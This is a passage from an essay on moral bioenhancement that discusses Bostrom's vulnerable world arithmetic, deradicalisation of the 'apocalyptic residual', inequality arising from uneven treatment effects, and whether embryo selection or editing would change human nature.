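Persson and Savulescu would accept some of these dangers to prevent ultimate harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) examines how much protection a change in people's motives would bring. He hypothesises that technology may reach a point where civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless states become far better at preventing crime and cooperating with each other.

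An invention might let ordinary individuals kill millions of people. Bostrom calls those who would use it, whatever the consequences for themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to destroy civilisation, and he treats each tenfold range for that number as roughly equally likely.

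His figure comes from assuming that the number needed lies somewhere between one and 10,000, a range of four tenfold steps. Halving the number of attackers covers only about 0.3 of a step, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, so it averts disaster in 0.3 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 per cent, of cases.

This is much gloomier than the earlier arithmetic on lone actors, which was based on an assumed average of only about one attack per century. If there would otherwise be a hundred attacks in a century, halving the number would still leave fifty.

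Changing motives helps more when few people have the power to cause a disaster. A dangerous technique might at first require specialist skills and a particular kind of laboratory, and better screening of the people who work there could give a few years to prepare other defences. Similarly, only a few states could start a large nuclear war, and Bostrom observes that the danger would be much smaller if those states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

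For problems like climate change, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some share of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent, or less than £300 for someone who earns £30,000, might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became more altruistic and it took 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent to tempt them, humanity would be safe from temptations worth between £300 and £600, but not from larger ones.

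Bostrom concludes that changing preferences could support other measures but would offer "only very partial protection" unless people re-engineered human nature worldwide. He sees more promise in preventive policing and global governance, though he says almost nothing about their dangers. In his most extreme example, everyone wears cameras and microphones around their necks, which would give governments even more power to abuse than a moral enhancer would.

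In a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that governments use deradicalisation to shrink the "apocalyptic residual", the small group of people who would destroy civilisation if they could. This would target those people instead of making everyone slightly kinder. If one attacker were enough to cause a catastrophe, it would still have to reach nearly all of them.

### A wider moral gap

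Even a successful treatment would probably help some people more than others. Ram-Tiktin's worry about equality of opportunity depends on three assumptions: that the treatment would work best on people who were already clever and well behaved, that people could not improve much morally without improving their cognitive, social and psychological abilities, and that their genes would limit how far they could improve.

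The first assumption is doubtful. Mentoring in Germany brought the greatest moral benefits to children with the least prosocial mothers, and oxytocin seems to increase trust mainly in distrustful men. An intervention could therefore narrow the gap, but nobody knows whether a more powerful treatment would follow the same pattern.

If some people gained more than others, those who gained less could improve and still lose out. Suppose that half of the population gains 0.5 SD and the other half 0.1 SD, and that judges must score at least two SD above the old average. The share who qualify rises from 2.3 per cent in each half to 6.7 per cent in the first and 2.9 per cent in the second, so 70 per cent of qualified candidates now come from the first half. If the number of judges stays the same, people in the second half will get fewer of the posts, even though more of them qualify.

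Someone who refused the treatment would fall further behind. A man who scores one SD below average is currently ahead of 16 per cent of people. If everyone else gained 0.5 SD, he would be ahead of only 7 per cent. He would be no worse than before, but his neighbours might come to see his ordinary bad temper as a disorder. A court might also punish him more severely because he could have taken the treatment.

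A man who did not change would also gain something, because his neighbours would be kinder to him and honest enough that he could leave his bicycle unlocked. The gap would therefore do more damage to his reputation and career than to his daily life. Most other kinds of inequality are different: if his neighbours became richer, for example, he might no longer be able to afford his rent.

### Would human nature have changed?

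If human nature means the way people typically behave, the history of slavery and violence shows that it can change without any biomedical help.

If human nature means the dispositions people are born with the potential to develop, one way to test whether it had changed would be to stop the programme and raise the next generation exactly as parents raise children today. If those children turned out like today's people, human nature would not have changed. By this standard, embryo selection and heritable editing could change human nature, but schooling and drugs would not. Selection might change it only slightly. The gain of 0.12 SD estimated earlier for choosing among five embryos with a weak genetic test would leave the old and new distributions overlapping by about 95 per cent. Editing could go further, because it could introduce genetic variants that no human has ever had.

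Changes that leave human nature as it is could be reversed, which is both a risk and a safeguard. If Buchanan and Powell are right that hostility to outsiders appears when people feel threatened, a generation that learned kindness at school could still turn violent during a famine or an invasion. But the same flexibility would allow the children of people changed by a badly designed programme to grow up differently from their parents.

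Sandberg and Fabiano are more concerned about what happens when people can choose their dispositions. Until now, natural selection has limited what people could be like, and this has given them common traits by which to judge their choices. Someone who could change what she cared about would have no such fixed traits to judge by.

Their own calculations are somewhat reassuring. A selfish person among typical people would usually get more of what she wanted by becoming more prosocial, since others would then cooperate with her. A complete altruist would do more good by giving some weight to her own interests. A person who already valued both her own interests and those of others would have no reason to change, and most people are close to that point. But these calculations assume that only one person chooses while everyone else stays the same, which would not be true if the treatment were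 available to all.
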